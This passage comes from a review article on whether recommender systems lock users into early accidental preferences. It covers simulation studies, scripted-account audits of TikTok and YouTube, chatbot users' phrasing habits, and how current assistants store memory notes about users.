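where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\delta=0.01$ and a neutral user, this is 50 percent. A click on the first showing raises it to 54 percent, and a skip lowers it to 46. After three clicks it is 62 percent, and after three skips 38. But if the user starts with an interest of 0.5, the chance is above 99.9 percent, and three early skips make practically no difference. Early accidents matter in this model mainly for items about which the user has hardly any opinion.

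Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each showing five out of 100 items per step for 5,000 steps:

- *Optimal Oracle* knows every $\delta$ and shows the items with the largest values.
- *Oracle* knows the user's current interests and shows the items she likes most.
- *Thompson sampling* and *UCB* learn from clicks, using the exploration rules described earlier.
- *Random* picks any five items.

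Tastes moved fastest with Optimal Oracle, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. Under the paper's long-run formulas, tastes move about seven times as fast with Optimal Oracle as with Random. Every recommender except Random soon narrowed its selection to about five items.

Exploration slows the drift because it spreads recommendations over more items, so interest in each one changes less often. With 10,000 items, UCB takes 2,000 steps to show each item once. But exploration can't prevent the drift, because interest in any item with a positive $\delta$ will eventually drift without limit if the item keeps being shown, and even purely random recommendations keep showing every item.

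Exploration can also make the drift faster. Suppose the user's interest in item A is 0.95 with a $\delta$ of 0.002, and her interest in item B is 0.90 with a $\delta$ of 0.009. A recommender that ranks items by her actual interests and shows one at a time will normally keep showing A, so her interests change slowly. If we add random noise of up to ±0.1 to both scores, B appears in 28 percent of rounds. Her interest in B then grows faster than her interest in A and typically overtakes it within about a hundred rounds. From then on the recommender favours B, and her interest in B responds more than four times as strongly as her interest in A. In the paper's simulations, adding some noise to Oracle sped up the drift in this way, but adding more slowed it down again.

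In the model, only limiting how often each item appears stops the drift completely, and this requires a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time. With such a supply, the drift stopped under Random, UCB and Thompson sampling but not under the two oracles. This remedy is less useful when an item stands for a whole topic, since a video service gets new fishing clips every day but seldom a new topic.

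*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies a recommender in which a reaction to one item also changes the scores of similar items. The paper assumes that a user is a little more likely to enjoy an item than the system predicts if the item's score is positive, and a little less likely if it is negative. The system therefore keeps underestimating the strength of the user's preferences, and each correction moves the user's profile further in the same direction. Only a profile with no preferences stays the same, and any other moves steadily away from it.

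In simulations by Kalimeris and colleagues, the 5 percent of items that best matched the initial profile came to dominate the recommendations. Their model guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence that first impressions become permanent. The model defines the user's true tastes relative to the system's current estimate, so the user has no independent taste that could contradict a wrong profile.

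They also ran a three-week test on Facebook with 37,000 users in each group. For users whose recommended videos had averaged more than 25 percent borderline nudity over a week, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Overall interaction with content rose by up to 2 percent. The result supports the intervention but not necessarily the theory behind it, because the same gain could arise if the system had overestimated these users' interest from the start.

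### The diversity paradox over time

Some studies have found that recommenders broaden what each person consumes while concentrating total demand on fewer items, a pattern known as the *diversity paradox*. Others have found that recommenders narrow individual consumption. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same simulation can produce both findings, depending on the comparison.

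The simulations used Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and Last.fm listening records of 366 people. Eight recommenders retrained every month for two simulated years. For each choice, a user followed the recommender with probability $\eta$, the *adoption rate*, and otherwise chose alone. The adoption rate ranged from 0 to 1. The individual Gini coefficient measured how unevenly each person's consumption was spread over the items they had consumed, and the collective Gini coefficient measured how unevenly total consumption was spread over the catalogue.

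At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates generally spread their consumption more evenly. The difference was slight on Amazon and large on Last.fm. Collective consumption on Amazon became more concentrated. With SpectralCF, the most extreme recommender, the Gini coefficient was 0.71 at zero adoption and 0.95 at full adoption. In one comparison using SpectralCF, coffee got 36 percent more purchases at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets got 86 percent fewer. On Last.fm, collective consumption changed little.

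Over time, the same users' individual consumption became steadily less even at every adoption rate, including zero. A higher adoption rate gave users a more diverse starting point, but the decline afterwards was similar. Someone who follows recommendations can therefore have more varied consumption than someone who doesn't, even while consumption narrows for both.

Consumption also narrowed in the runs with zero adoption, which serve as an unpersonalized control, so the recommender can't be the only cause. One likely cause is the rule users follow when they choose without the recommender. It draws 40 percent of candidates from items popular with everyone, 40 percent from those the user has consumed most and 20 percent from unfamiliar ones. Past choices therefore keep coming back as candidates, much as they do in the urn.

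The measure may also contribute to the rise. For example, a customer might buy coffee half the time and each of five other products a tenth of the time. After two purchases, her Gini coefficient is 0 whatever she bought, because she has bought either one product or two in equal amounts. As her history grows, the coefficient approaches 0.33, although her tastes have not changed. Barlacchi and colleagues define the measure on the user's consumption history, so some of the rise may reflect longer histories. Comparing equal numbers of recent purchases at each date would avoid this problem.

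An increase in measured diversity can be misleading too. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, users spread their listening more evenly, but mostly among music they already knew. The simulation also provides little evidence about new users, because Barlacchi and colleagues kept only people who were active for at least three months of each year, partly to reduce cold-start problems, and trained the recommenders on months of real data before the simulation began.

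### How simulated users choose

The clicking rule matters as much as the recommender, because it determines what feedback the recommender gets when a user's profile is wrong. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) tested 14 such rules against the real behaviour of 2,461 MovieLens users over 24 periods of 30 days. Under some rules, simulated users always took the top two recommendations or always picked two at random. Under others, they were less likely to choose items lower in the list.

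No single rule was realistic for every user or every purpose. The rule that put the most weight on the top of the list most often came closest to users' real mix of genres, but with a standard recommender called ItemKNN, it was the best rule for only 26 percent of users. A different rule best predicted which films people watched in each period, but even it matched at least one film in no more than 4 percent of periods. That rule also gave the worst genre match most often.

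Ungruh and colleagues then gave each user the rule that had fitted them best with ItemKNN and tested this "mosaic" with other recommenders. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match of genres, the score rose from 0.873 to 0.878 with one recommender and from 0.873 to 0.875 with another. These gains are statistically significant but small, and random recommendations scored up to 0.864. Each profile began with real ratings, which probably keep the genre mix realistic whatever the simulation adds. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a simulation reproduces the effects of recommendations accurately.

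Recommendations also influenced the real behaviour in this comparison. Chaney and colleagues point out that MovieLens recommends films by collaborative filtering, which uses the behaviour of similar users, and that its data probably favour similar methods. A simulation can match such data partly because it reproduces the original recommender's influence.

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach simulated 50 rounds of recommendation in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026). The simulation's users followed a very simple rule, picking one of 30 recommended items at random and rating it about 4 out of 5. The researchers ran eight algorithms and a popularity baseline on four datasets of films, music and product reviews, and tracked accuracy, diversity, popularity and fairness.

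Almost every algorithm came to concentrate its recommendations on fewer items. Some of the most accurate ones, including two linear models, also covered less of the catalogue over time. Two neural models continued to recommend a larger share of it, though one of them was only moderately accurate. The accuracy figures need some caution because the study split all the accumulated data at random into training and test sets, so later test sets contained choices that the algorithm itself had brought about. As with the decoy profiles described earlier, a recommender can predict reactions to its own selection well and still fail to identify what users would have preferred.

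Holzleitner and colleagues also tested two ways of re-ranking recommendations. One promotes less popular items, and the other matches the popularity of recommended items to that of items in the user's history. When given enough weight, both reduced popularity bias throughout the 50 rounds on the larger MovieLens dataset, but the effects were sometimes small on sparser data. Because the re-ranking continued in every round, the experiment does not show whether a temporary correction would last. The hysteresis that Zeng and colleagues found suggests that it might not.

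Researchers could not use this clicking rule to study recovery from an early mistake. A simulated user who hates fishing rates a recommended fishing video as highly as one about her favourite subject, so her feedback can never correct the profile. A matched-copy test with this rule might show lasting differences between the copies only because the simulated users' tastes did not affect their ratings.

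### Simulated users built on language models

Recent simulations use language models to play the users, so choices can depend on an item's content. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a written profile based on real Amazon purchases. In each of 15 cycles, the language model read the user's profile, some recent choices and a list of recommendations, then picked one item. The recommender then retrained on everyone's choices. The study simulated 5,000 users for office products and 20,000 for toys.

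The study compared two traditional recommenders, which score each item separately, with two generative ones, which produce a short code for an item one part at a time. Similar items can share the first parts of their codes, so a bias towards one code can affect a whole group of items. The generative recommenders generally kept each user's recommendations more varied and made users less alike. But the codes they produced could still narrow to a smaller part of the possible range. This narrowing was stronger when the codes were based on patterns in user behaviour rather than the items' meaning, and larger models kept more variety.

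The simulated users' profiles also changed. At regular intervals, the language model reviewed each user's choices and updated the profile, keeping the original as an anchor. The narrowing may therefore reflect changes in both the simulated tastes and the recommender's estimate of them. Running the same users with frozen profiles would separate the two. Yang and colleagues note that updating only at intervals makes a profile less sensitive to individual unusual choices, so their design deliberately weakens one way a chance choice could have a lasting effect.

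Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, came closer to a matched-copy test. They simulated the same 200 users twice for eight rounds. In one run, the instructions told the users to broaden their horizons, and in the other, to rely on the recommendations. The study defines *bubble escape potential* in each round as

$$\text{BEP}_t=\frac{\text{categories shown to the exploring users}}{\text{categories shown to the relying users}},$$

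with both numbers added up over all users. A ratio near 1 means that trying to escape makes little difference. This separates users who have a narrow feed because they want one from users who can't get out of it, which diversity alone can't do. It also bears on the definition of lock-in, since it tests whether a user's own later behaviour can change the feed.

Feng and colleagues found a tension between accuracy and the potential to escape, and found that adding mild randomness to the recommendations did not help. The formula may partly explain the second result. If exploring users see eight categories and relying users see four, the ratio is 2. If random recommendations add two categories for everyone, the ratio falls to 10/6, or 1.67, even though both groups now see more. The ratio can also rise just because relying users' feeds have become narrower. Reporting both counts along with the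 ratio would be safer.

The two versions of each user behave differently in every round, so their feeds would differ even if the system deleted all its data after a day. A test of whether early accidents have lasting effects could give the two versions different instructions for the first two rounds and the same instructions for the remaining six.

*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) simulates people whose daily schedules, moods and budgets affect when and why they look at recommendations. For example, the same person may look mainly for travel accessories before a trip and for furniture after moving house. Temporary needs like these would be a realistic source of accidental signals in a matched-copy test.

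These simulated people matched real ones fairly well on single choices. When the real person had rated half of the films in a set, the simulated person identified 82 percent of the films correctly. But small errors in each choice can build up over many rounds of retraining, which a test of single choices can't detect. Simulated users who reason about every choice are also unlikely to misclick, so researchers would have to add misclicks deliberately.

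### From simulated users to real ones

The studies differ both in what drives the simulated choices and in what the researchers varied.

| Study | What drives choices | What differs between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Fixed tastes and list position | Recommender, retraining |
| Mansoury and colleagues | List position | Recommender |
| Jiang and colleagues | Interests that clicks and skips change | Recommender, number of items |
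| Kalimeris and colleagues | Tastes tied to the system's estimate | Strength of personalization and drift |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Recommendations, popularity and past choices | Adoption rate, recommender |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | Chance | Recommender, re-ranking |
| Yang and colleagues | A written profile that changes | Recommender, item codes, model size |
| Feng and colleagues | A written profile and instructions | Instructions in every round, recommender |

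Tastes become extreme only in the models of Jiang and colleagues and of Kalimeris and colleagues, and in both the result comes from the assumed response to exposure. The model described at the start instead assumes that inherent tastes keep pulling the user back, so the effect of one stray item fades to about a tenth of its initial size in ten rounds. More simulations can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because that depends on how people respond.

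The finding that users become more similar has better support, because Chaney and colleagues found it with fixed tastes and with several kinds of recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues found it on Amazon but hardly at all on Last.fm, so the effect also depends on the catalogue and the data.

Narrowing and dependence on early accidents can occur separately. In the urn with unequal tastes, the feed narrows to the user's preferred topic whatever she clicks on first. But two copies of a user could each have a feed covering ten topics and share none of them because of a single early click. A measure of diversity would show no problem with either feed, so the path dependence would be visible only by comparing the copies.

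Most of these simulations also begin after the period when an accident would matter most. In the larger MovieLens dataset used by Holzleitner and colleagues, the average user already has 96 ratings, so one wrong click would make up about 1 percent of the record, whereas it would be a new user's entire record. The simulation by Chaney and colleagues starts without any history, but it does not give copies of the same user different first clicks.

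Existing software could run the missing test with fairly small changes. Both Yang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could start with empty histories, force a few first clicks and leave the rest of the loop unchanged. They would also need to let simulated users reject the whole list and repeat the test with several clicking rules. If the copies stayed different under all those rules with their tastes fixed, the recommender would be a much more likely cause of the difference than the assumptions about users.

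## Testing for lock-in on live platforms and in user logs

Outside a simulation, nobody knows what a user truly likes, so it is hard to explain why a profile lasts. Suppose a man watches a fishing clip on his first day with a video service, and a year later a fifth of the clips he watches are about fishing. He may have liked fishing all along, or the clip may have changed what the service showed him, and perhaps his tastes too. Economists call lasting differences between people *heterogeneity* and the effect of past events on later behaviour *state dependence*. Both make a user's later behaviour resemble his early behaviour, but only state dependence can produce lock-in.

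### What logs can and cannot show

Logs can show how often early behaviour recurs and how long it persists, but not why. As the Pólya urn showed, even unlimited click records can't distinguish fixed tastes from the effects of early clicks.

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to get around this with extra assumptions. They treat a table of ratings as the sum of users' true ratings and ratings that a recommender brought about, and they acknowledge that separating the two is otherwise impossible. They assume that the recommender works from similarities between items, that users accept its suggestions with a constant probability $\alpha$, and that its influence is limited. The method breaks the table into patterns, such as a shared liking for war films, each with a strength $\sigma$. Under the assumptions, feedback inflates each strength:

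$$\sigma_{\text{obs}}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{1-\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}.$$

Solving this formula for the true strength with $\alpha = 1$ reduces an observed strength of 1 to 0.62, but one of 0.2 only to 0.19. The method thus attributes much of a strong pattern to the recommender, even if the pattern reflects real taste. On data from MusicLab, a music-download experiment that varied social influence, its score was higher for strong influence (0.15) than for weak (0.11), as expected. But the formula works only if $\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{true}}^2$ is below 1, meaning that feedback dies out by itself. Because the method assumes this, it can estimate how much recommendations affected ratings overall, but it can't test for lock-in.

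### Randomized first items and scripted accounts

Logs are much more informative if the service chose something at random. For example, it could show a fishing clip first to a random half of its new users and a different clip to the rest. Apart from chance, both groups would contain the same share of fishing fans, so if the first group still watches more fishing a year later, the first clip must be the cause.

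The comparison has to include everyone in both groups. Comparing people who watched the fishing clip with people who skipped it would bring back the original problem, because fishing fans are more likely to watch. But including everyone makes the effect look small. If 10 percent of users watch the clip and this adds 5 percentage points to their later share of fishing clips, the group average rises by only half a percentage point. A platform with millions of new users could detect that, but outside researchers can't usually choose what a platform shows.

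Researchers can use *test accounts*, which follow a script. Two accounts whose scripts differ only in their early clicks simulate users with the same fixed tastes. If their feeds stay systematically different, the platform is the cause. Such a test can't show how a person would have reacted to either feed.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), four scripted accounts replayed the same 60 videos from a real person's viewing history. One account then continued with the next 60 videos that person had watched, while the others followed the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar. The researchers did this for 125 histories, most of them from people who watched far-right content.

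On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of partisan content. Their continued partisan viewing therefore seems to come more from their own choices than from YouTube's recommendations at the time. But in this design, everything the person went on to watch counts as preference, even if earlier recommendations had helped form the taste for it.

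Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at people who had watched several far-right videos shortly before the accounts diverged. The gap between the person's viewing and the recommendations was wider after such a burst. The researchers conclude that a burst reflects a change in the person's preferences and that the recommender doesn't overreact to it. The wider gap is only indirect evidence for this, because recommendations could also have become more partisan after a burst, but by less than the person's viewing did.

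### How quickly TikTok picks up an interest

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how fast TikTok responds to a new account's interests. Between June and August 2024 they ran 42 test accounts, each set up to favor gaming, food or both. Most watched about 3,000 videos over a week. The researchers used a language model to judge from each video's description and hashtags whether it matched the account's assigned interests. If it did, the account liked the video, watched it again one to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise the account moved on after 5 to 10 percent of the video.

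| Interest | Videos before matching content rose sharply | Matching share of all videos | Correlation between matching share and hashtag variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% | −0.92 |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% | −0.80 |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% | −0.71 |

In most cases the rise came within 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of viewing. The accounts with both interests treated gaming and food alike, yet in the long run gaming made up about 49 percent of their feeds and food only 18 percent. If early chance events had determined which topic dominated, as in an urn with two equal topics, the shares averaged over all accounts should have been about equal. A difference between the topics is a more likely explanation. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming videos may be easier to classify, or that the supply of videos may differ.

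The last column shows that accounts with more matching videos saw less hashtag variety, the study's measure of exploration. Some of this difference is built into the measure, since gaming videos tend to share hashtags. The ratio of unique hashtags to all hashtags also falls as an account watches more videos, and some gaming accounts watched about 1,700 while others watched about 3,000. Even in the gaming condition, about a third of the videos did not match, so TikTok was still showing other topics. The study also has no neutral comparison because TikTok removed the accounts without assigned interests.

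These accounts sent the same strong signals every time they saw a matching video. The results therefore measure how fast TikTok adapts to a steady interest, not what happens when someone watches one gaming clip by accident and never wants another. A system that gives recent behaviour a lot of weight will pick up a mistaken interest quickly but can also drop it quickly once the user's behaviour changes, so fast adaptation isn't in itself a sign of lock-in.

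### When a seeded interest fades

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reports that some early interests disappeared almost completely. The researchers ran 68 test accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. To seed an interest, an account searched for a topic and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 matching videos. It then waited a day and spent about an hour a day on the main feed for up to 15 days. The polarising topics were flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison.

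One group of 32 accounts watched 25 cooking videos and then 25 on a polarising topic. Videos on these two topics soon made up about 70 percent of their feeds, but nearly all of them were about cooking. After three days, the accounts searched for and watched another 25 videos on the polarising topic, and this had almost no effect.

Cooking came first for every account in this group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from that of topic. Results from another 32 accounts suggest that the topic matters a great deal. Each of these accounts seeded only a polarising topic, though it still watched and liked cooking videos when the feed offered them. There were eight accounts for each of four topics, and the number of videos they saw on their seeded topic over 15 days differed widely between topics.

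| Seeded topic | Videos on that topic, eight accounts together | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | Cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first, then cooking took over after about five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed dominant, with about a quarter cooking |

The same amount of seeding produced a lasting feed for US politics and almost nothing for climate change. Pecher and colleagues note that the leading hashtags for vaccination and US politics are about equally popular, so popularity alone can't explain the difference. TikTok may deliberately limit topics that attract misinformation, but the experiment can't confirm this. To test whether order also matters, half of the accounts would need to seed cooking first and the other half last.

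Political leaning was more persistent. Accounts seeded with videos from one side, left or right, continued to see mostly videos from that side. But they also continued to like only videos from that side, so this is again a response to consistent behaviour. Four other accounts were seeded equally with videos from both sides and liked both. The political videos in their feeds were about 85 percent left-leaning at the start and about 90 percent at the end. Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events may have contributed to this.

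### How long such findings last

Test results can go out of date within a few years as platforms change. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky et al., 2025) repeated earlier TikTok experiments about three years after the first of them. Following a creator had affected the feed most in the original studies, but watch time had the strongest effect in the repeat. The average similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had fallen from 35 to 10 percent.

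TikTok's own changes may not explain all of this. Mosnar and colleagues had to reconstruct missing code and alter parts of the method, and they found that results could depend on how they measured similarity. When they used the proportion of hashtags two videos shared, accounts in different countries were about a tenth as similar to each other as accounts within the United States. When a single shared hashtag counted as a match, similarity was about 65 percent between countries and 80 to 90 percent within the United States.

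They also requested their accounts' data from TikTok under European data-protection law. The watch histories were almost exactly right, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same happened with non-automated accounts that used only the website. Baumann and colleagues and Pecher and colleagues also ran their accounts in a web browser, so TikTok's recommender may have received mainly watch times from those accounts.

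A matched-copy test needs baseline pairs because even identical accounts can have low similarity. Without that baseline, a similarity of 10 percent between copies with different first clicks could look like a large effect of those clicks.

Researchers also have to check that the platform registered the early signal. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a pilot in which accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not get noticeably partisan feeds. The researchers then made 20 accounts search for partisan channels and watch 50 of their videos a day for three days. Even so, only 17 passed a check of their feeds. Without such a check, a researcher could mistake a signal that never registered for one whose effect had faded.

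### Attempts to reverse a profile

The most direct evidence on lock-in comes from experiments that build a profile and then change the account's behaviour. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this on YouTube, using the histories of 44 people who watched a lot of far-right content. Each test account replayed 30 videos from one of these histories, then switched to the history of a moderate viewer. They repeated the test three times for each far-right history.

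In the sidebar, far-right recommendations disappeared within 30 to 40 videos. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right videos remained after 90. When the initial history was 120 videos long instead of 30, the homepage took longer to adjust. The sidebar adjusted about as quickly as it had with the shorter history, probably because it depends more on the video that is playing.

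Later viewing therefore undid most of the effect of the early history, but the test was too short to show whether the effect that remained on the homepage would also fade. The test accounts went through months' worth of viewing in two or three days, so a system that gives old viewing less weight as time passes, as well as when new viewing comes in, might behave differently for real users.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested reversal in TikTok's mobile app using near-identical copies of an account. To make the copies, they recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok about the videos it watched and skipped, then sent the same data from new accounts. In a check with cooking videos, the original and four copies had statistically indistinguishable shares of cooking in their feeds, well above the shares for accounts with no history.

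The main experiment tested three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), with five runs for each. An account watched 25 videos from search results and then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching only those on its topic. The topic made up 38 to 45 percent of those 200 videos, compared with 1.5 to 8.5 percent for accounts that skipped everything. Copies of the account then rejected the topic for the next 200 videos, either by skipping its videos or by marking them "Not Interested".

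Skipping videos and using the button both reduced the topic's share of the feed. In a preliminary test, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16 percent for those that skipped it and 4.75 percent for those that used the button. The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no history of watching cooking. In the main experiment, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) also found YouTube's equivalent button the most effective of the methods it tested.

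For another 200 videos, some copies went back to watching the topic while others kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the copy that went back saw significantly more of the topic than the copy that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

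A relapse in this sense doesn't prove that TikTok had kept the old profile, because even a new account that starts watching cooking videos should get more of them than one that rejects them. To test for a surviving profile, the researchers would have needed to compare the relapsing copy with an account that started watching cooking videos for the first time. If cooking returned faster for the old account, some trace of its history must have survived. The absence of a relapse is also weak evidence that the profile was gone, because with 200 videos per account and about a tenth of them on the topic, the test can detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more.

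Stronger evidence of persistence comes from real people on X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction and led them to follow conservative activists. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect on their views or whom they followed, according to a summary by Nature Asia.

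Gauthier and colleagues partly attribute this asymmetry to people continuing to follow those activists after turning the algorithm off. The early influence can therefore persist in the list of accounts a user follows, even if the recommender retains no data about the user. This is state dependence in real users, but it followed weeks of exposure among people who already used the platform, not a stray click by a newcomer. The experiment also didn't assign people's earlier feed settings, so those who switched the algorithm on may have differed from those who switched it off.

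### An experiment with a single accident

None of these experiments measured the lasting effect of one accidental signal, but the copying method makes such a test possible. Researchers could send TikTok the same history of 100 videos from two new accounts, except that one account watches a fishing clip to the end and the other skips it. Some pairs should have identical histories, as a baseline. Other accounts should watch 25 fishing clips, to confirm that the method can produce an effect.

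Changing when the accidental view of the fishing clip occurs in an account's history would test path dependence directly. If it is the first event for one account and the hundredth for another, and all other events are the same, both histories contain the same evidence. A lasting difference between the accounts would mean that the order matters. A larger effect just after the late view would not be enough to show this, since many systems give more weight to recent events.

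After the initial history, all accounts should follow the same script for at least 1,000 videos. The script should watch videos on each topic with a fixed probability, including a small one for fishing. An account that always skips fishing videos would quickly erase the effect of the accident, while one that always watches them would turn the accident into a steady interest. A mildly curious person falls somewhere in between, so the researchers should try several probabilities for fishing, such as 0, 10 and 30 percent.

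In the reversal phase that follows, all accounts would skip every fishing clip for 200 videos, then start watching them. If fishing clips return to the feed faster for the accounts that had the accident, the platform has kept some trace of the accident that the feed no longer showed.

The researchers would need to measure the feeds without influencing them. Kaplan and colleagues found a way to request an account's next 200 videos without reporting whether the account watched them. Suppose fishing normally makes up 1.5 percent of a feed, as fitness did for accounts that skipped everything, and the accident doubles this. If the feeds varied only because of chance in which videos were selected, about eight pairs would give an 80 percent probability of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the underlying share of fishing also varied between otherwise identical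 accounts, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the test would need about 70 pairs. Finding no effect in a smaller study would be weak evidence that early accidents don't matter.

### Habits among chatbot users

People can also repeat their early behaviour out of habit, even if the system stores no profile of them. In the chatbot study by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, people who used an expression in their first five sessions later used it up to 49 times as often as people who had not. Fixed habits alone can produce ratios this large.

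Suppose one user in ten says "please" in half of their sessions, everyone else says it in 2 percent of theirs, and no session influences the next.

| | Zhu and colleagues' data | Example with fixed habits |
|---|---|---|
| Users who say "please" in their first five sessions | 17% | 18% |
| Later use among those users | 29% | 27% |
| Later use among the others | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Ratio of later use | 11.5 | 12.5 |

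The example nearly matches all the observed figures, even though saying "please" early has no effect on anyone in it. The much lower ratio for an arbitrary letter doesn't rule out fixed habits either, because people probably differ much more in politeness than in how often they use a particular letter.

The regression that Zhu and colleagues used to allow for such differences is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{u,k})=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Prime}_u+\beta_2 k+b_u.$$

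Here $p_{u,k}$ is the probability that user $u$ uses the expression in session $k$, and $\text{Prime}_u$ is 1 if the user used it in the first five sessions and 0 otherwise. The random intercept $b_u$ represents the user's general tendency to use the expression. For "please", the estimate of $\beta_1$ meant that early use multiplied the odds of later use by 79. This multiplier ranged from 13 to 242 across the 13 expressions.

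The regression doesn't remove selection, because it assumes that $b_u$ is unrelated to $\text{Prime}_u$. In the example with fixed habits, 53 percent of the people who say "please" early say it habitually, compared with 0.4 percent of the rest, and the model would attribute much of this difference to early use. Even before any regression, the odds of later use in the example are about 17 times as high among early users as among the rest.

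Their evidence on the order of sessions is more informative. The curves they fitted imply about 14 kinds of task but only 3.5 kinds of phrasing by the twentieth session. Consecutive requests also became more alike over time, and this pattern almost vanished when the researchers shuffled each user's sessions. Shuffling would make no difference if people had fixed habits and chose independently each time, so users do settle down. But this doesn't prove path dependence, because someone might try several phrasings and settle on the one she would have preferred regardless of which she tried first.

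Shuffling can also miss real path dependence. In a Pólya urn, for example, early draws affect later ones, but shuffled records look just like the originals.

The renewed variety in phrasing among users who switched to GPT-4 is also hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues compared these users' last few GPT-3.5 sessions with each other and with their first few GPT-4 sessions. But the users chose when to switch, and some may have switched because they had a new kind of task. The sessions before and after the switch may also have been further apart in time than the GPT-3.5 sessions were from each other. A comparison with people who stayed on GPT-3.5 over a similar period would help separate these explanations.

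The logs run from April 2023 to May 2024, so they cover older models and a period when many people were new to chatbots. They identify users by anonymized IP address, so several people can appear as one user, or one person as several. A user's first recorded session also may not have been their first time using a chatbot.

A chatbot provider could test the effect of early phrasing by randomly showing new users different examples on the opening screen. Half might see short commands and the other half polite, conversational requests. If the two groups still phrased their requests differently after 20 sessions, this would suggest that the examples had a lasting effect, because random assignment makes users' prior habits an unlikely explanation.

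## Deciding what an assistant stores about a new user

Chatbot users can settle into habits even if the chatbot stores nothing about them. The largest assistants now also have *assistant memory*, notes about a user that the assistant keeps between conversations and reads when it answers. An early remark can then affect later conversations through these notes as well as through the user's habits. A new user's notes come from only one or two conversations, so the assistant has to decide what to write down when it has the least information about the user.

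### From a remark to a later prompt

A language model retains nothing between conversations. It works only from the text it receives, called the prompt, so assistant memory works by adding text about the user to that prompt. Suppose a new user mentions that she is vegetarian and asks for help with a dinner for six on Saturday. A typical system then goes through five steps.

1. *Extraction.* A model reads the conversation and writes short notes, such as "is vegetarian" and "is hosting six people on Saturday". It may also write "enjoys entertaining", which she never said.
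2. *Storage.* The system saves each note, often with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
3. *Merging.* After later conversations, a model adds notes, rewrites old ones or deletes them. "Is hosting six people" might become "often cooks for groups".
4. *Retrieval.* When she asks a new question, the system looks for notes that seem relevant.
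5. *Insertion.* The system puts those notes into the prompt with her question, and the model answers using both.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe a common form of retrieval. If $q$ is the embedding of the new question and $m$ that of a stored record, the system computes

$$\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

for every record and takes the $K$ records with the highest values. This measures how closely the topics match, but not whether a record is true. A wrong note about food will come up for a question about food just as readily as a correct one.

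A guess can be recorded as a fact during extraction or merging. If a later prompt contains only the note "enjoys entertaining", nothing in it shows that the note was based on a single dinner.

### What current assistants save automatically

When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without such a request. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, announced a new version that combines information from many conversations and revises it over time. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also draw on saved notes, the user's instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

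Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Memory is on by default for individual users and covers things such as their work, the people in their lives and how they like Claude to communicate. Some business customers still have an older version, which updates a single summary every 24 hours.

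Users once had to tell Google's Gemini what to remember, but it now remembers past conversations automatically, according to heise online's *Google AI Gemini now automatically remembers past chatbot conversations*. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Google was extending automatic memory from paying subscribers to free users outside Europe. According to ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of companies' terms, Google states in its privacy notice that Gemini uses past chats to generate "personalized insights".

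The three services differ most in how they treat sensitive subjects.

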